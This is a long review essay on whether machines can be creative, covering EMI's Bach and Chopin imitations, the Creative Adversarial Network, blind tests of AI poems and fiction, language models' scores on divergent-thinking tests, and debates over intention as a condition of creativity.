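Hassabis hoped the move was a first glimpse of AI that would help solve scientific problems, and people now use its name for what they hope AI will do in other fields. In January 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote on X that a "Move 37" is when an AI trained by trial and error finds actions that are new, surprising and secretly brilliant even to experts. He added that an AI could not learn to do this by imitating experts. *What was so great about Move 37?*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a writer who says they have never played Go, reports a similar use of the term for effective ideas "that no human would ever consider".

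Both versions require more than the original move provides. Move 78 had the same estimated probability, and a human did consider it. AlphaGo also relied a good deal on imitating human play. When Silver and colleagues compared policy networks inside the search, the one trained to copy people did better than the stronger one that had gone on to learn from self-play. They presumed this was because people consider a more varied set of promising moves. Self-play and search provided the judgement that could overrule the imitating network's suggestions.

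The criterion was also easier to check in Go than in most fields. The final score showed whether the play was effective, and a network trained beforehand estimated how unlikely each move was. In mathematics, a proof can replace the score, but no comparable figure exists for how unlikely a person was to find the idea. Experts have to say whether they would have thought of it, usually after seeing the answer.

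## Music, pictures and poems that pass for human work

Unlike a game of chess or Go, a piece of music doesn't end with a result, so people who wanted to judge a program's art have mostly asked an audience. *The Turing test and artistic creativity* (Boden, 2010) applied Turing's test to art. As quoted by Gajewska, Boden says a program passes if its work is "indistinguishable from one produced by a human being" and/or if people see as much aesthetic value in it as in human work. Both are product criteria, and a program can meet one without the other, since listeners may be unable to tell whether a person or a program wrote a piece that bores them. Boden thought programs had already passed occasionally. Her examples included AARON, a painting program by the artist Harold Cohen, and Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI), by the American composer David Cope.

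### How EMI recombined a composer's scores

Cope began the program in 1981, when he owed someone an opera and could not start it. He wanted it to generate music in his own style so that he could object to it and write something else, according to Garcia (2015) in *Algorithmic Music*.

The idea behind EMI is older than computers. Mozart left a dice game with 176 bars of music, in which each of 16 positions has 11 possible bars and a throw of two dice picks one. That gives $11^{16}$ pieces, about 46 quadrillion, and they all work because he wrote the bars to be interchangeable. Cope wanted to do the same with music that nobody had written to be cut up. When he shuffled the beats of two Mozart sonatas at random, he got "musical gibberish". Cope, in *Recombinant Music*, an article from 1991, explains how EMI avoided this:

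1. It looks for signatures, short patterns that recur in several of the composer's works, usually near the ends of phrases. It compares the steps between notes, because the notes themselves can mislead. Two bars of Mozart share fewer than half their pitches, but counted in half steps their melodies move by 0, −1, 1, 4, −3, 1 and by 0, −1, 1, 3, −2, 1. If the program lets each step be off by one, the bars match.
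2. It cuts the rest of the music into fragments and labels each by its harmonic function, for example as the home chord or the chord that leads back to it, and by where in the phrase it stood.
3. It takes the order of labels from one of the original works as a template and fills each slot with a randomly chosen fragment that has the right label. The signatures stay where they were. Finally it moves notes up or down so that the joins are smooth.

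The program relied on a good deal of human judgement. Cope decided how loosely two patterns could match. If he set the limit too strictly, the program missed signatures, and if he set it too loosely, it counted anything as a signature. Someone also had to pick source works that were alike in key and metre, and Cope prescribed the form for at least one Mozart imitation.

### The Oregon concert and Hofstadter's response

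In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter made a prediction about music as well as chess. He wrote that it was a "grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit" to think that a cheap music box might soon turn out pieces Chopin or Bach could have written. In *Sounds Like Bach*, he describes finding an EMI mazurka in one of Cope's books in 1995 and playing it on his piano. He had loved Chopin all his life and felt sure he couldn't be taken in, but the piece seemed to him to express something. He admits he would have paid it little attention if he had merely read how the program worked.

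In October 1997 (the date given by Vogt, Murray and Tong), the pianist Winifred Kerner played three pieces at the University of Oregon, one by Bach and two in his style. The computer program EMI had written one of the imitations, and Steve Larson, who taught music at the university, had written the other. The audience voted that EMI's piece was the real Bach and that Larson's was the computer's. Larson told the New York Times that it was "very disconcerting" that a program could dupe people.

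The concert is the best-known result about EMI, but it was a single vote on one piece by each composer. Hofstadter played short pieces to many lecture audiences, and usually about two thirds of the listeners picked the genuine Bach. He also reports that nearly all the composition and theory teachers at the Eastman School of Music once took an EMI mazurka for Chopin. Hutson (2003), in *Artificial Intelligence and Musical Creativity*, found that nobody had run a formal study. By his account, non-musicians were right about half the time and most musicians did only slightly better. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare mention a 1992 test with 2,000 visitors at an AI conference and the verdict that it had "absolutely no scientific value". So EMI could sometimes fool experts with pieces Cope helped choose, but nobody knows how often.

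Hutson also played EMI's music to Peter Child, a composer at MIT. Child found one piece "dull and repetitive" but guessed that a person had written it, so the piece met only half of Boden's criterion.

Hofstadter refused to call EMI trivial, which he thought would be cowardly. Instead, he was gloomy because Chopin, music or the human mind might be "a lot shallower" than he had believed. None of these possibilities implies that EMI has depth. They also don't quite follow from the evidence, because EMI worked with Chopin's own scores. A moving EMI mazurka suggests that much of what moves people in Chopin survives in short patterns and their order, but it doesn't show what it took to come up with those patterns.

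### From imitating a style to departing from one

Hofstadter found one comfort, quoted by Garcia, in the fact that EMI "doesn't generate style on its own". On this view, a creative program has to do more than imitate Bach convincingly.

Hofstadter's 1979 passage already contained both ideas, though his later position looks like a revision made to keep the machine out. Just before the remark about the music box, he had predicted that composing programs would turn up "no new kinds of beauty" for a long time. EMI refuted his remark about Chopin and Bach but not this prediction, so he was falling back on something he had written eighteen years before the concert. Hutson objects that if composing in an existing style isn't creative, then neither were Beethoven's symphonies from the second onwards. But Beethoven had made the style he was continuing, and he kept changing it. The only change of style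 that can be credited to EMI was in Cope's own music. He heard the influence of the composer György Ligeti in EMI's imitations of his work and changed his writing to hide the debt.

Hofstadter's second fallback was that programs lacked a "motivating core" of human emotion and desire, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Can Computers Compose?* (1996), which announced a debate between him and Cope. No piece of music could meet that requirement. In the same announcement, Cope warned against defining creativity so narrowly that the definition rules out programs. A demand for new styles avoids this problem because a program might meet it, and some researchers set out to build one that would.

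### A network trained to resist classification

*CAN* (Elgammal, Liu and colleagues, 2017) started from the generative adversarial network, or GAN, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator makes pictures, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones in a training collection. A GAN trained on paintings learns to make pictures that look like existing paintings, and Elgammal and colleagues did not consider this creative. They held people to the same standard, arguing that no creative artist today would paint in the Baroque manner except ironically.

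Their Creative Adversarial Network (CAN) gives the discriminator a second job. It learns to sort 75,753 paintings into 25 styles, from the Early Renaissance to Pop Art. The generator then gets two signals. It does well if the discriminator takes its picture for art, and it pays a penalty if the discriminator can tell which style the picture belongs to:

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\frac{1}{K}\log p_k+\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)\log(1-p_k)\right]$$

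Here $K$ is the number of styles and $p_k$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to style $k$. The penalty is smallest when every style gets the same probability, which is 4 percent if there are 25 styles, and it grows without limit as the probability of any one style approaches 1. A perfect Impressionist landscape therefore counts as art but still earns the generator a large penalty. This balance between familiarity and novelty comes from the psychologist Colin Martindale, who held that artists must keep changing because audiences tire of what they know, but only as much as necessary because people dislike what is too strange.

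The pictures were mostly abstract, though the network could paint recognisable subjects. When Elgammal and colleagues removed the penalty but kept the training in styles, it produced hazy portraits and landscapes. A subtler problem is that the formula rewards a picture that sits evenly between known styles as much as one in a style nobody has seen.

They then asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk whether an artist or a computer had made each picture, and collected ten answers per picture. The human works were 25 Abstract Expressionist paintings and 25 works shown at the 2016 Art Basel fair. A second experiment used higher-resolution pictures from the plain GAN, and workers answered five other questions about each picture before judging whether an artist or a computer had made it.

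| Pictures | Judged to be by an artist, question asked first | Same question, asked last |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract Expressionists | 85% | 85% |
| CAN | 53% | 75% |
| Plain GAN | 35% | 65% |
| Art Basel 2016 | 41% | 48% |

People took CAN's pictures for human work more often than pictures from Art Basel, a leading art fair. This is weak evidence about departing from existing styles, because the plain GAN also beat the fair in the second experiment. Elgammal and colleagues concede that pictures from a system that copied human art perfectly would be taken for human work even more often. They had also left out Art Basel works with clear figures or obvious brush strokes, which are the clues a viewer would look for. The answers for the same CAN pictures shifted by 22 points when the question was asked last, so it is an unstable proxy.

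In another experiment, 21 viewers rated how intentionally each picture seemed composed. CAN's pictures scored 3.3 out of 5 and the artists' scored 2.7, though the researchers had expected the artists to score higher. The result casts doubt on whether viewers can see intention in a picture.

In the most relevant test, art history students compared CAN's pictures with those of the version that had learned styles but had no penalty for fitting them. They judged CAN's picture more novel 59 percent of the time and more appealing 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The penalty for fitting known styles made a modest difference that trained viewers could see.

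### Poems and fiction judged blind

Writing programs were still easy to detect in 2016. In a contest that year, no judge mistook a computer's sonnet for a person's, and only one of the three short story judges was fooled at all, according to Undark's *Can a Computer Be Creative?* (2016). In the next year's contest, at Dartmouth College, the only winner to convince a majority of judges that it was human was a program that played musical accompaniment, according to the Neukom Institute, which ran the contest.

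Large language models changed this quickly. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery gave 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a famous poet and five that ChatGPT-3.5 had written in that poet's style. Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare* lists Chaucer, Dickinson and Plath among the poets. The participants did slightly worse than chance at telling the poems apart. In a second experiment 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, and those who were not told who wrote them preferred the AI's, as Nature Asia (2024) reports. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI's poems were plainer and easier to follow, and that people expected to like human poems more, so they assumed the ones they liked were human. If so, the two halves of Boden's criterion are not independent, because people's guesses about whether a person wrote a poem depend partly on whether they like it.

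Ernest Davis was unimpressed, as he makes clear in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024). He and the participants can both be right, since a banal poem is often easy to enjoy. The participants were ordinary readers, and whether a machine meets the criterion depends a good deal on who is reading.

Expert judges have since compared human and AI fiction. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, recruited 28 writers, nearly all trained in American creative writing programmes, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. For each passage, the writer received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a summary of the content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. Three of the writers judged each pair of human and AI versions without knowing which was which, and none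 judged their own work. They preferred the human version in 82.7 percent of cases.

Next, the researchers trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time, leaving out the passage it would have to imitate. After this training, the writers preferred the AI version 62 percent of the time. The 131 lay judges preferred the AI version both before and after the training.

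*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), an earlier paper, appears to draw on the same 28 writers, so the two papers are one body of evidence. It adds 516 general readers and separates quality of writing from closeness to the author's style. After the model's extra training, a trained reader had a 58 percent chance of choosing the AI's passage for quality and 74 percent for style. The trained readers also agreed with one another more than before, with a reliability of 0.67 on quality compared with 0.41, where 0 is chance, so the result isn't just noise. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97 percent of the passages models wrote from instructions alone and 3 percent of those from the specially trained model.

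All of this is still imitation. The passages were short and took their events from a real author's text, and the writers were not using their own voices, although they could choose whom to imitate. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had the same effect on trained writers under controlled conditions that EMI had on some music teachers on some occasions. The experiment didn't test whether a machine could meet Hofstadter's demand for a new kind of beauty.

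While judging blind, the writers had justified their choices by narrative voice, imagery, syntax and the inner life of the characters. A few weeks later, Chakrabarty interviewed 21 of them about having preferred passages by a machine. Many lost confidence in their taste, and some began to see the point of writing as process and intention rather than the quality of the text. Chakrabarty and Dhillon call one such reaction "criteria reframing". These writers were revising their criteria, though perhaps not entirely. Some may have cared from the start who was writing, and the blind format had given them no chance to say so.

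### What a label changes

The reverse experiment keeps the work the same and changes what people believe about its maker. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four such experiments with 1,708 people. Participants liked an artwork less, saw it as less creative and felt less awe when its label said that AI had made it. The effect was stronger among those who believed that only humans can be creative. Porter and Machery's raters also scored a poem lower on 13 qualities when they thought it was by AI, whoever had actually written it.

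Millet and colleagues call this a bias that protects a shaken belief in human uniqueness. Their evidence fits that explanation, but people who think "creative" describes a person's act would produce the same pattern without being biased. They would give a lower creativity rating to a picture that no person made, because the label tells them something relevant to the rating.

People have reasons to care where a work comes from. Readers who learn that a war memoir was invented may think less of it even if they judged the writing correctly. Hofstadter had always heard music as a direct message from one soul to another, and if nobody sent the message, he had been wrong about where the music came from, though not necessarily about the notes. Createquity's *Artificial Intelligence and the Arts* (2012) describes a stricter view, that EMI's pieces are not art because the program intends nothing,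 although the same pieces could be art if a human had made them.

An interest in a work's origins can't fully explain the penalty, however. Porter and Machery's 14 qualities included rhythm and beauty, and the AI label lowered ratings for at least 13 of the 14. A poem has the same rhythm whoever wrote it. Gajewska summarises a 2020 study in which people also found paintings less beautiful when they believed that AI had made them. Bias is the better explanation when the label lowers ratings of something the audience can see or hear for itself. People may reasonably direct awe and admiration at a maker, so lower ratings for those don't necessarily show bias.

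Labels don't fully explain the preference for human work either. Without labels, trained writers still preferred the human passages by a wide margin until the model was trained on each author's complete works.

In 2022 *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, one of the two AI pictures that Gajewska's students later rated, won first prize for digital art at the Colorado State Fair. Jason Allen had made it with the image generator Midjourney, which the rules allowed because the category was open to work that used digital technology in the creative process. The judges had not realised that Midjourney was an AI program, but they said they would have given the picture the prize anyway. Many artists were furious about how Allen had made it, something the fair had never told its judges to consider.

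## Creativity tests written for people

Psychologists have spent decades scoring people's creativity with written tests, which gives them a standard of comparison that audiences judging poems and pictures rarely have. Most of these tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to an open-ended question.

### How the three tests work

In psychologist J. P. Guilford's Alternative Uses Test, people list uses for an ordinary object, such as a brick or a paper clip, usually in two or three minutes. Scorers count the uses (fluency) and the categories they fall into (flexibility). They also score originality, often by how rare each answer is among test takers.

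When participants listed uses for an object, Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021), in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, gave no points for a use that more than 10 percent of them named, one point for 3 to 10 percent, two for 1 to 3 percent and three for less than 1 percent. For a rubber band, tying up hair earned no points and using it as dental floss earned three. A person's originality score therefore depends on who else took the test, and when. Using a paper clip to change the card in a phone was a rare answer a decade earlier, but by 2021 it was one of the most common.

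The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, named after the psychologist E. Paul Torrance, use a wider range of tasks. The verbal version has six activities. In one, people list unusual uses for an object. In others, they ask questions about a picture, improve a toy or imagine the results of an impossible event, such as all children becoming giants for one day a week. The tests score fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration (the amount of detail in an answer). The company that marks them compares each person with a national sample. Its scorers accept only answers relevant to the task, which is a weak check on effectiveness.

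Olson and colleagues wanted a test that needed no human scorers. Their Divergent Association Task (DAT) asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, and a program scores the first seven valid ones. It uses GloVe, which represents each word as a list of numbers learned from billions of web pages, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. The score is the average distance between the 21 possible pairs, times 100:

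$$\text{DAT} = 100 \times \frac{1}{21}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\cos(v_i,v_j)\right)$$

Here $v_i$ is the list of numbers for word $i$, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. As an example with made-up distances, suppose someone names only three words, cat, dog and thimble. If cat and dog are 0.30 apart, cat and thimble 0.85, and dog and thimble 0.83, the average is 0.66 and the score is 66. Replacing dog with treaty, which is 0.95 from cat and 0.90 from thimble, raises the score to 90. Real scores mostly fall between 65 and 90.

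People's DAT scores are fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.73 between two attempts two weeks apart. The correlation with originality on the Alternative Uses Test was weaker, at 0.32 among 285 students, so each score accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. Olson said in a press release, which Medical Xpress republished in 2021, that the task measures "only a sliver of one type of creativity".

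### What language models scored

In 2022 GPT-3 did well on the Alternative Uses Test but was less original than people. GPT-4 did much better the following year. In *The originality of machines* (2023), Guzik, Byrge and Gilde gave the Torrance verbal test to GPT-4 eight times and to 24 students. Assistants copied out the model's answers by hand so that the scorers could not tell them from the students'. All eight GPT-4 entries scored in the top 1 percent of a national sample of 2,718 students for fluency and originality. The 24 students averaged the 59th percentile for originality, although some also reached the top 1 percent, as the University of Montana reported that year.

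The students had a time limit and GPT-4 did not, though the test capped the number of answers. Giving more answers raises the chance of giving a rare one, so part of GPT-4's originality score may be due to fluency. But fluency can't be the whole explanation, because in the activity about an impossible event, the scorers counted 95 percent of GPT-4's answers as original and 24 percent of the students'.

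Haase and Hanel (2023), in *Artificial muses*, found a smaller difference. They asked 100 people for uses of five objects and compared their answers with those of five chatbots. Six judges who did not know the source of each answer rated the two groups about equally original on average. GPT-4 came out after these ratings, so only an automatic scorer rated its answers. An average of 9.4 of the 100 people scored higher than GPT-4 on each object, ranging from none for a tyre to 29 for a ball. The researchers had asked the chatbots what one can do with each object, without asking for unusual uses.

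In *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024) compared 151 people with 151 separate GPT-4 sessions. To remove the advantage in fluency, they told each session to give as many answers as the person it was paired with. GPT-4 was more original on every task, and on the DAT it averaged 84.6 to the people's 77.0. Its answers on the Alternative Uses Test were also longer, at about 15 words compared with 3. This may have affected the originality scores, because a program calculated them from semantic distance, and Olson and colleagues had warned in 2021 that the number of words in an answer affects such scores. The instructions also told everyone that ideas "don't have to be practical or realistic", so effectiveness was not required.

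In January 2026, *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) made the largest comparison, between 100,000 people's DAT results and 500 lists from each model. Several models released by June 2025 beat the average person, but none matched the average of the top half of people, let alone the top tenth. At its most random setting, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, higher than 72 percent of people's scores. That is close to the average of the top half, which would be at about the 79th percentile if scores follow a bell curve.

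The real gap is probably even smaller. Each person took the test once, and some of those in the top half were lucky and would score lower on a second attempt. Luck has almost no effect on the models' scores, which are averages over 500 lists.

The newest models have not pulled further ahead. In October 2026, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues gave the DAT 700 times to each of 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*. Their 26,585 human participants averaged 80.9. The published regression coefficients imply that the five OpenAI models averaged about 77 and the two Claude models about 79, while the Chinese model Kimi 2.6 scored about 83. The fitted curve peaks at roughly 100 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training, and then falls, although Zhuo and colleagues describe the benefit of size only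 as diminishing. They had to guess the size of the OpenAI and Claude models, but the pattern held when those models were excluded.

The choice of human participants affects the comparison as much as the choice of model. People averaged 77.0 in Hubert and colleagues' sample and 80.9 in Zhuo and colleagues', so the same GPT-4 result would be 7.6 points above the first average and 3.7 above the second.

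Other association tests give mixed results. In *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025), leading models matched the general public, and the best person scored 0.85 to the best model's 0.83. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025), every model outscored the average person across three tasks that involved combining ideas. The models gave a valid factual association 59 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for people, probably largely because of the models' broad factual knowledge. According to *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026), comparisons of people and models contradict one another, probably because their methods differ.

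The results support the claim that models had outscored the average person on several tests by 2024, but not that they had outscored the best people. The exception is the Torrance test, where eight entries from one model reached the highest percentile that the scoring allows.

### Whether a score means the same thing for a machine

The most damaging result for the DAT as a test of machines comes from *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026), which scored lists of nouns drawn at random from WordNet, a large database of English words. No family of models scored higher than these lists at any setting. A random draw has no creative ability, so a high score alone can't show that a program is creative.

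The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because many nouns in a large dictionary are technical terms, which the DAT's rules forbid. Nakajima and colleagues partly dealt with this by replacing GloVe with a scoring program that is less sensitive to rare words.

In a different check, Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues had asked each model for any ten words, and every model scored lower than when it was asked for words as different as possible. This shows that the models follow the instruction, but a person could also follow it by picking words at random from a dictionary, which few people would call creative.

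The test works for people because they are not allowed to do this and find it hard to do in their heads. Someone who thinks of "cat" tends to think of "dog" next, and Olson and colleagues reasoned that a high score requires the ability to reach remote ideas or hold back obvious ones. The score is a proxy for that ability, and the reason for trusting it depends on how human memory works, so a program can get the same score without the ability.

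This doubt became pressing only when programs started taking the tests, but it also applies to people. Psychologists already worried that scores on the Alternative Uses Test mean different things in different countries and decades.

Nakajima and colleagues proposed a revised task, in which the ten nouns must differ from one another and relate to a given word. For "unity", the answers from the model Gemini 2.0 Flash included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Smaller models often did best, while more advanced model families gave words that were more fitting but less varied.

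There were good reasons for the change, and they predated the models' success. The standard definition of creativity had always required effectiveness as well as originality. A 2018 study of word associations found that random answers scored highest for novelty and lowest for appropriateness, and Olson and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that their task measured originality better than appropriateness. Beaty and Johnson, in *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis* (2021), found that semantic distance tracked people's ratings of novelty almost perfectly but their ratings of creativity only moderately. Models can do well on the revised task, so it doesn't exclude them by design.

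A second doubt is that the tests predict creativity but do not define it. Runco's *The Misleading Definition of Creativity Suggested by AI* (2025) replies to Guzik and colleagues that the Torrance tests only estimate creative potential, so a person who scores highly may never make anything creative. Runco uses this point to support a new definition that considers the maker, but it doesn't depend on that definition. He and a colleague had called divergent thinking an indicator of potential in the title of a 2012 article, and McGill University announced the DAT in 2021 as a measure of "one aspect of creative potential".

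Psychologists trust these tests because people who do well on them also tend to do well on other creative tasks. Researchers would have to show this separately for models. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues began to test it by having three models write haikus, film synopses and very short stories. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all three kinds of writing, as it had on the DAT. But their main measure of creative writing, like the DAT, was based on semantic distance, so the agreement may reflect the shared method. They accept that establishing what the DAT measures in models needs more work.

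A model may also have seen the test in training. Published research is full of unusual uses for bricks and paper clips, and Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues could not find out whether the commercial models had been trained on the Divergent Association Task (DAT). Nakajima and colleagues found a hint that they had, since most model families scored higher when the prompt told them to maximise their DAT score without explaining what the test was. Guzik and colleagues had chosen the Torrance test partly because its publisher keeps it private.

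This worry is also common in testing, since Olson and colleagues gave participants random selections of problems to stop them from sharing answers. The worry weakens the results on public tests but doesn't explain GPT-4's result on the private one.

Guzik and colleagues suggested a revision with a much weaker justification. They concluded that, by accepted definitions and methods, AI was creative in the sense of producing novel and unexpected output. They also wrote that GPT-4's performance could mean psychologists should revise the tests "to differentiate between human and AI-generated creative outputs". A test revised for that purpose would measure whether a person or a machine gave an answer, so a dull human answer could pass while a good machine answer failed. Their other suggestion, to test whether people and models can pick out the ideas that would work, is better because it applies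 to both.

### Sameness across many answers

All of these tests score one person at a time, so they can miss how often the same answers recur across lists, which matters once many people use the same model. In Hubert and colleagues' study, GPT-4 named "elephant" in 98 of its 151 lists, whereas the most common word among the people, "dog", came up 28 times. Hubert and colleagues counted 748 different words from the people and only 317 from GPT-4. GPT-4 still got the higher average score because the DAT compares only the words within each list.

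Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. GPT-4-turbo used "ocean" in more than 90 percent of its lists, and GPT-4 used "microscope" in 70 percent. They report 1.4 percent for "car", the most common human word, but this is probably a share of all words rather than of lists, since 25 of the 151 people in Hubert and colleagues' study named it. The contrast with the models is large either way.

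In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, people wrote very short stories, some with the help of ideas from a language model. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative on average, and the less creative writers gained the most. But the AI-assisted stories were also more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone.

Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett reported in 2025 that different models' answers to creativity tests resemble one another more than different people's answers do, so switching to another company's model may not add much variety. Models differ more in longer writing, where Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that each model's stories formed a separate cluster.

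Similarity among a model's answers is a poor reason to deny that any one of them is creative. Hubert and colleagues treated 151 sessions as 151 participants, but the sessions are more like one person taking the test 151 times and forgetting each attempt. That person would repeat themselves too. In Boden's terms, the idea might be new to its maker every time but new in history only once. Similarity is a much stronger objection to claims about what models add to a culture, because the hundredth copy of a clever idea adds very little.

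The older way of scoring originality, by how rare an answer is in a sample, could already penalise repetition. Suppose a model gives the same unusual use for a brick in 60 sessions out of 100, and no person ever thinks of it. Scored against a human sample, as Guzik and colleagues scored GPT-4, the answer earns full marks every time. If the sample were the model's own 100 sessions, the answer would earn nothing under Olson and colleagues' point system, because it appeared in more than 10 percent of them. Olson and colleagues counted this dependence on the sample as a drawback, and it is one when comparing people from different countries. But researchers who replaced rarity scoring with semantic distance also lost a way to penalise repetition.

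How much a model repeats itself also depends on its settings. When Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues made GPT-4's choice of words more random, it repeated itself less and its average DAT score went up.

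## Criteria about the maker: intention and human authorship

Psychological tests score answers without regard to who gave them, and the standard definition of creativity also leaves out the maker. In October 2023, the same year that GPT-4 reached the top percentile on the Torrance test, Mark Runco, one of the two psychologists who had named that definition, proposed changing it. In *Updating the Standard Definition of Creativity to Account for the Artificial Creativity of AI* (2023), he wrote that recent developments in AI "compel an update". He reviewed proposals to add surprise, value, authenticity and intentionality, and judged the last two the most useful for distinguishing human creativity from artificial creativity.

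Runco recommended two conditions for the definition because they separate humans from AI, which he had already told apart. That is an odd reason, since people usually define a thing first and then find out what qualifies. Any trait that humans have and AI lacks, such as a pulse, would also separate them, even if it had nothing to do with creativity.

### What Runco means by authenticity and intention

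In his 2025 review, Runco described authenticity as honest self-expression, which requires a self to express and some independence from what other people expect. He described intentionality as choosing mindfully, as when somebody keeps exploring instead of settling for the first solution. He added that people often find their own problems, while AI suggests hypotheses only when someone prompts it.

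Runco's best argument is that psychologists want to explain creativity well enough to teach it, and they can learn little from a finished product about how someone made it. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought it meaningless to ask whether submarines can swim. Runco thinks they can't, because a submarine makes no choices, and nobody could teach a person to swim by describing how a submarine moves through the water. This is a good reason for psychologists to study human processes separately, but it matters little to someone who wants to know whether a program can come up with a new drug.

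The conditions also don't always fit people. Runco lists intrinsic motivation, or interest in the work for its own sake, among the things AI lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Gaut's evidence that creative people often have other motives. Watson and Crick wanted to beat the chemist Linus Pauling to the structure of DNA, and Paul MacCready took up human-powered flight because he needed the prize money to pay his debts. In one experiment, psychology students thought of more creative titles for short stories when researchers offered them money. Runco could reply that intrinsic motivation is typical of human creativity, but lacking it would exclude AI only if it were necessary for creativity.

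In *The Misleading Definition of Creativity Suggested by AI*, Runco writes that AI cannot use the processes people use when they are creative. He then quotes Sam Bowman of the AI company Anthropic, who said in 2023 that the makers of chatbots "don't know what it's doing". If the makers didn't know what processes a model used, Runco had little basis for saying how far those processes differed from human ones. He also reasons that humans are authentically creative and AI works differently, so AI's creativity is at most artificial. By that reasoning, any difference from humans would make AI's creativity artificial, even a difference unrelated to creativity.

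In the same article, Runco accuses other people of changing the definition of creativity. He thinks businesses promote the idea that AI is creative because they have money at stake. But Runco was the one who changed the definition. Researchers who called AI's products creative because they were original and effective were using the definition that he and Jaeger had documented in 2012.

### Intention before generative AI

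Philosophers had required intention much earlier, for reasons that did not depend on AI. Gaut's spilled paint example comes from *The Philosophy of Creativity* (2010), which also denies that trees are creative. A tree may grow an elegant and distinctive canopy, but it has no beliefs or desires and so isn't acting.

In *Attributing Creativity* (2018), Elliot Paul and Dustin Stokes argued that a creative thing must be new, valuable and "produced in the right kind of way". They collected six accounts of what that way is, including one that requires the maker to have no clear path to the solution and another that requires the maker not to copy. They favour agency. Gaut's version of it, called "flair", requires the maker to act with purpose, understand the field, judge when its rules apply and evaluate the work along the way.

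One of their reasons is that "creative" is a term of praise, and people don't deserve praise for things they are not responsible for. Another is based on how people defend calling something creative. Someone who calls Jackson Pollock's *White Light* creative and is asked why will probably describe how he dripped and threw paint at a canvas on the floor. Paul and Stokes infer that this person was judging the process all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a similar example, in which someone admires a pattern of stones on a beach and then learns that the wind and waves arranged it. The pattern is still interesting to look at, but on this view they should stop calling it creative.

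Paul and Stokes grant that none of their arguments is conclusive on its own. In the Pollock example, a viewer might mention his method just as evidence that the painting was new, which the standard definition already requires. The beach example is stronger, but not everyone shares the intuition behind it. The art theorist Rudolf Arnheim and, in later work, Boden were willing to call natural things such as trees creative. Paul and Stokes count only a handful of philosophers who explicitly endorse the agency condition, though no other condition on the process has more support.

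Much of Runco's 2023 proposal was therefore old. The new part was that a psychologist put it into the general definition and gave AI as the reason. Gaut's condition had always excluded a human visitor to a studio, so he can't have designed it just to keep machines out. In 2021, Stokes and Paul wrote only that it "isn't clear" that computer programs are creative, because it isn't clear that they are agents.

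Psychologists can also have reasons unrelated to AI for looking at the creative process. *The Process Definition of Creativity*, a review by Adam Green and colleagues, argues that creativity is hard to measure partly because the standard definition describes products, while creativity consists of processes. It instead defines creativity as attention turned inward and constrained by the goal of generating something.

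### The case for dropping intention

Pearson and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same developments in AI. The first version of their preprint, *Creativity in the Age of AI*, argues that the main function of the word "creative" is to identify sources of new and valuable things as worth supporting. Its reason is that people who are called creative get promotions, funding and customers.

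The intentional agency condition used to help people decide which sources of creative work to support. A stipend for a painter whose one good picture came from knocking over some paint would be wasted, because it wouldn't lead to another. Pythagoras is said to have sacrificed an ox to the Muses after a discovery, which wouldn't have led to more discoveries either. Money spent on an image generator, however, does lead to more pictures. Pearson and colleagues conclude that the condition now makes people overlook a productive source.

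One proposal replaces intention with consistency. Under this proposal, an object is creative if it is novel, valuable and made by a system that can consistently produce novel and valuable objects. This excludes accidents such as spilled paint without referring to the maker's mind. Consistency is also much easier to test than intention, since one can ask a program for a thousand pictures and look at them.

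But the consistency criterion also admits many other things. Stokes and Paul had used the snowflake as an example of something new and beautiful that nobody would call creative, and clouds produce snowflakes very consistently. Pearson and colleagues accept that natural processes such as evolution can be creative, so they might accept clouds too. The criterion also counts against a person who has only one brilliant idea. Pearson and colleagues regard this as a strength and point out that people use "one-hit wonder" as an insult.

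The current version, *Creativity Reconsidered*, instead treats creativity as an ability to produce things that are novel, valuable and surprising. This makes it easier to count a person with only one idea as creative, because someone can have an ability and seldom use it. Requiring surprise might also rule out clouds, since nobody is surprised by another snowflake. But the Stanford Encyclopedia reports a different objection, that people do not call someone creative if they have the ability but never use it when given the chance.

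#### Counting words

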